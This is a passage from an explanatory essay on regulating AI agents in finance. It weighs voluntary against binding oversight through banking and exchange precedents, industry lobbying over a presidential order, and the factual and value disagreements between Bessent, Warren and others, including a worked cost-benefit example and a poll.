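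Compulsory supervision did not guarantee safety either. Washington Mutual, a savings bank with a compulsory federal supervisor, failed the day before Cox's announcement. Knight Capital lost its $460 million in 2012 even though the SEC's market access rule was already in force. The binding rule let the SEC punish Knight afterwards, but nobody had made sure beforehand that the firm followed it.

Voluntary standards can be a useful first step. In 1989, the SEC began asking exchanges to follow voluntary policies on testing their computers and planning for failures. In 2014, after the Flash Crash and several other breakdowns, it made such requirements binding through Regulation SCI. By then it had long experience of what exchanges could do, but agents may spread too quickly for regulators to wait 25 years.

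Companies can also weaken a voluntary system before it starts. A draft of the June order would have given the government 90 days to review a powerful model, but the signed version allowed only 30 after industry pushback, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. This conflicts with Bessent's statement to Warner in June that only the clearinghouse's deadline had changed. The government then kept its review framework private, which annoyed smaller labs (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Banks that rely on a reviewed model cannot judge how useful the review is unless they know what it tests.

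Binding rules are open to lobbying too, and large labs may favour rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. The Straits Times reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation does not show that OpenAI influenced the accord or the order. But with this much money at stake, the public needs to be able to see the rules, binding or not, and check whether companies follow them.

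### Disagreements about facts and about values

The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Bessent and Warren both want companies to bear the cost of their own failures. Bessent does not want the government to take responsibility for the labs' mistakes, and Warren does not want American families to bail out technology billionaires. Bessent, Amodei and the British regulators all accept some role for government, though the role Bessent accepts is much smaller.

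Several of their disagreements are about facts. Regulators can find out whether labs keep their promises by checking that the audits happen and that the labs fix the problems the auditors find. They could test whether a payment cap slows banks down by trying it at a few. It is harder to learn whether rules would make the US lose its lead over China, since many other things affect that lead, or how likely agents are to cause a financial crisis, since none has yet done so.

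Better evidence would not settle every disagreement about rules. Suppose everyone agreed that a rule would cost banks and their customers $2 billion a year and cut the annual chance of a $500 billion crisis from 1% to 0.5%. The rule would prevent an average of $2.5 billion in losses a year, more than its $2 billion cost. Some people would still oppose it, because the cost is certain and the crisis may never come. Others would accept a much higher cost, because many people would lose their jobs and homes in a crisis, and those people are not the ones who gain most from faster agents.

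In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development. The poll did not ask what respondents would give up in return.

Trump and Warren also disagree about who should decide. Trump trusts the president's judgement and the companies' promises. Warren considers the decisions too important to leave to "voluntary pledges and quiet notices", and wants officials to defend them before Congress. Even if the labs kept every promise in the accord, Warren could still object that the public had no say in what they promised.
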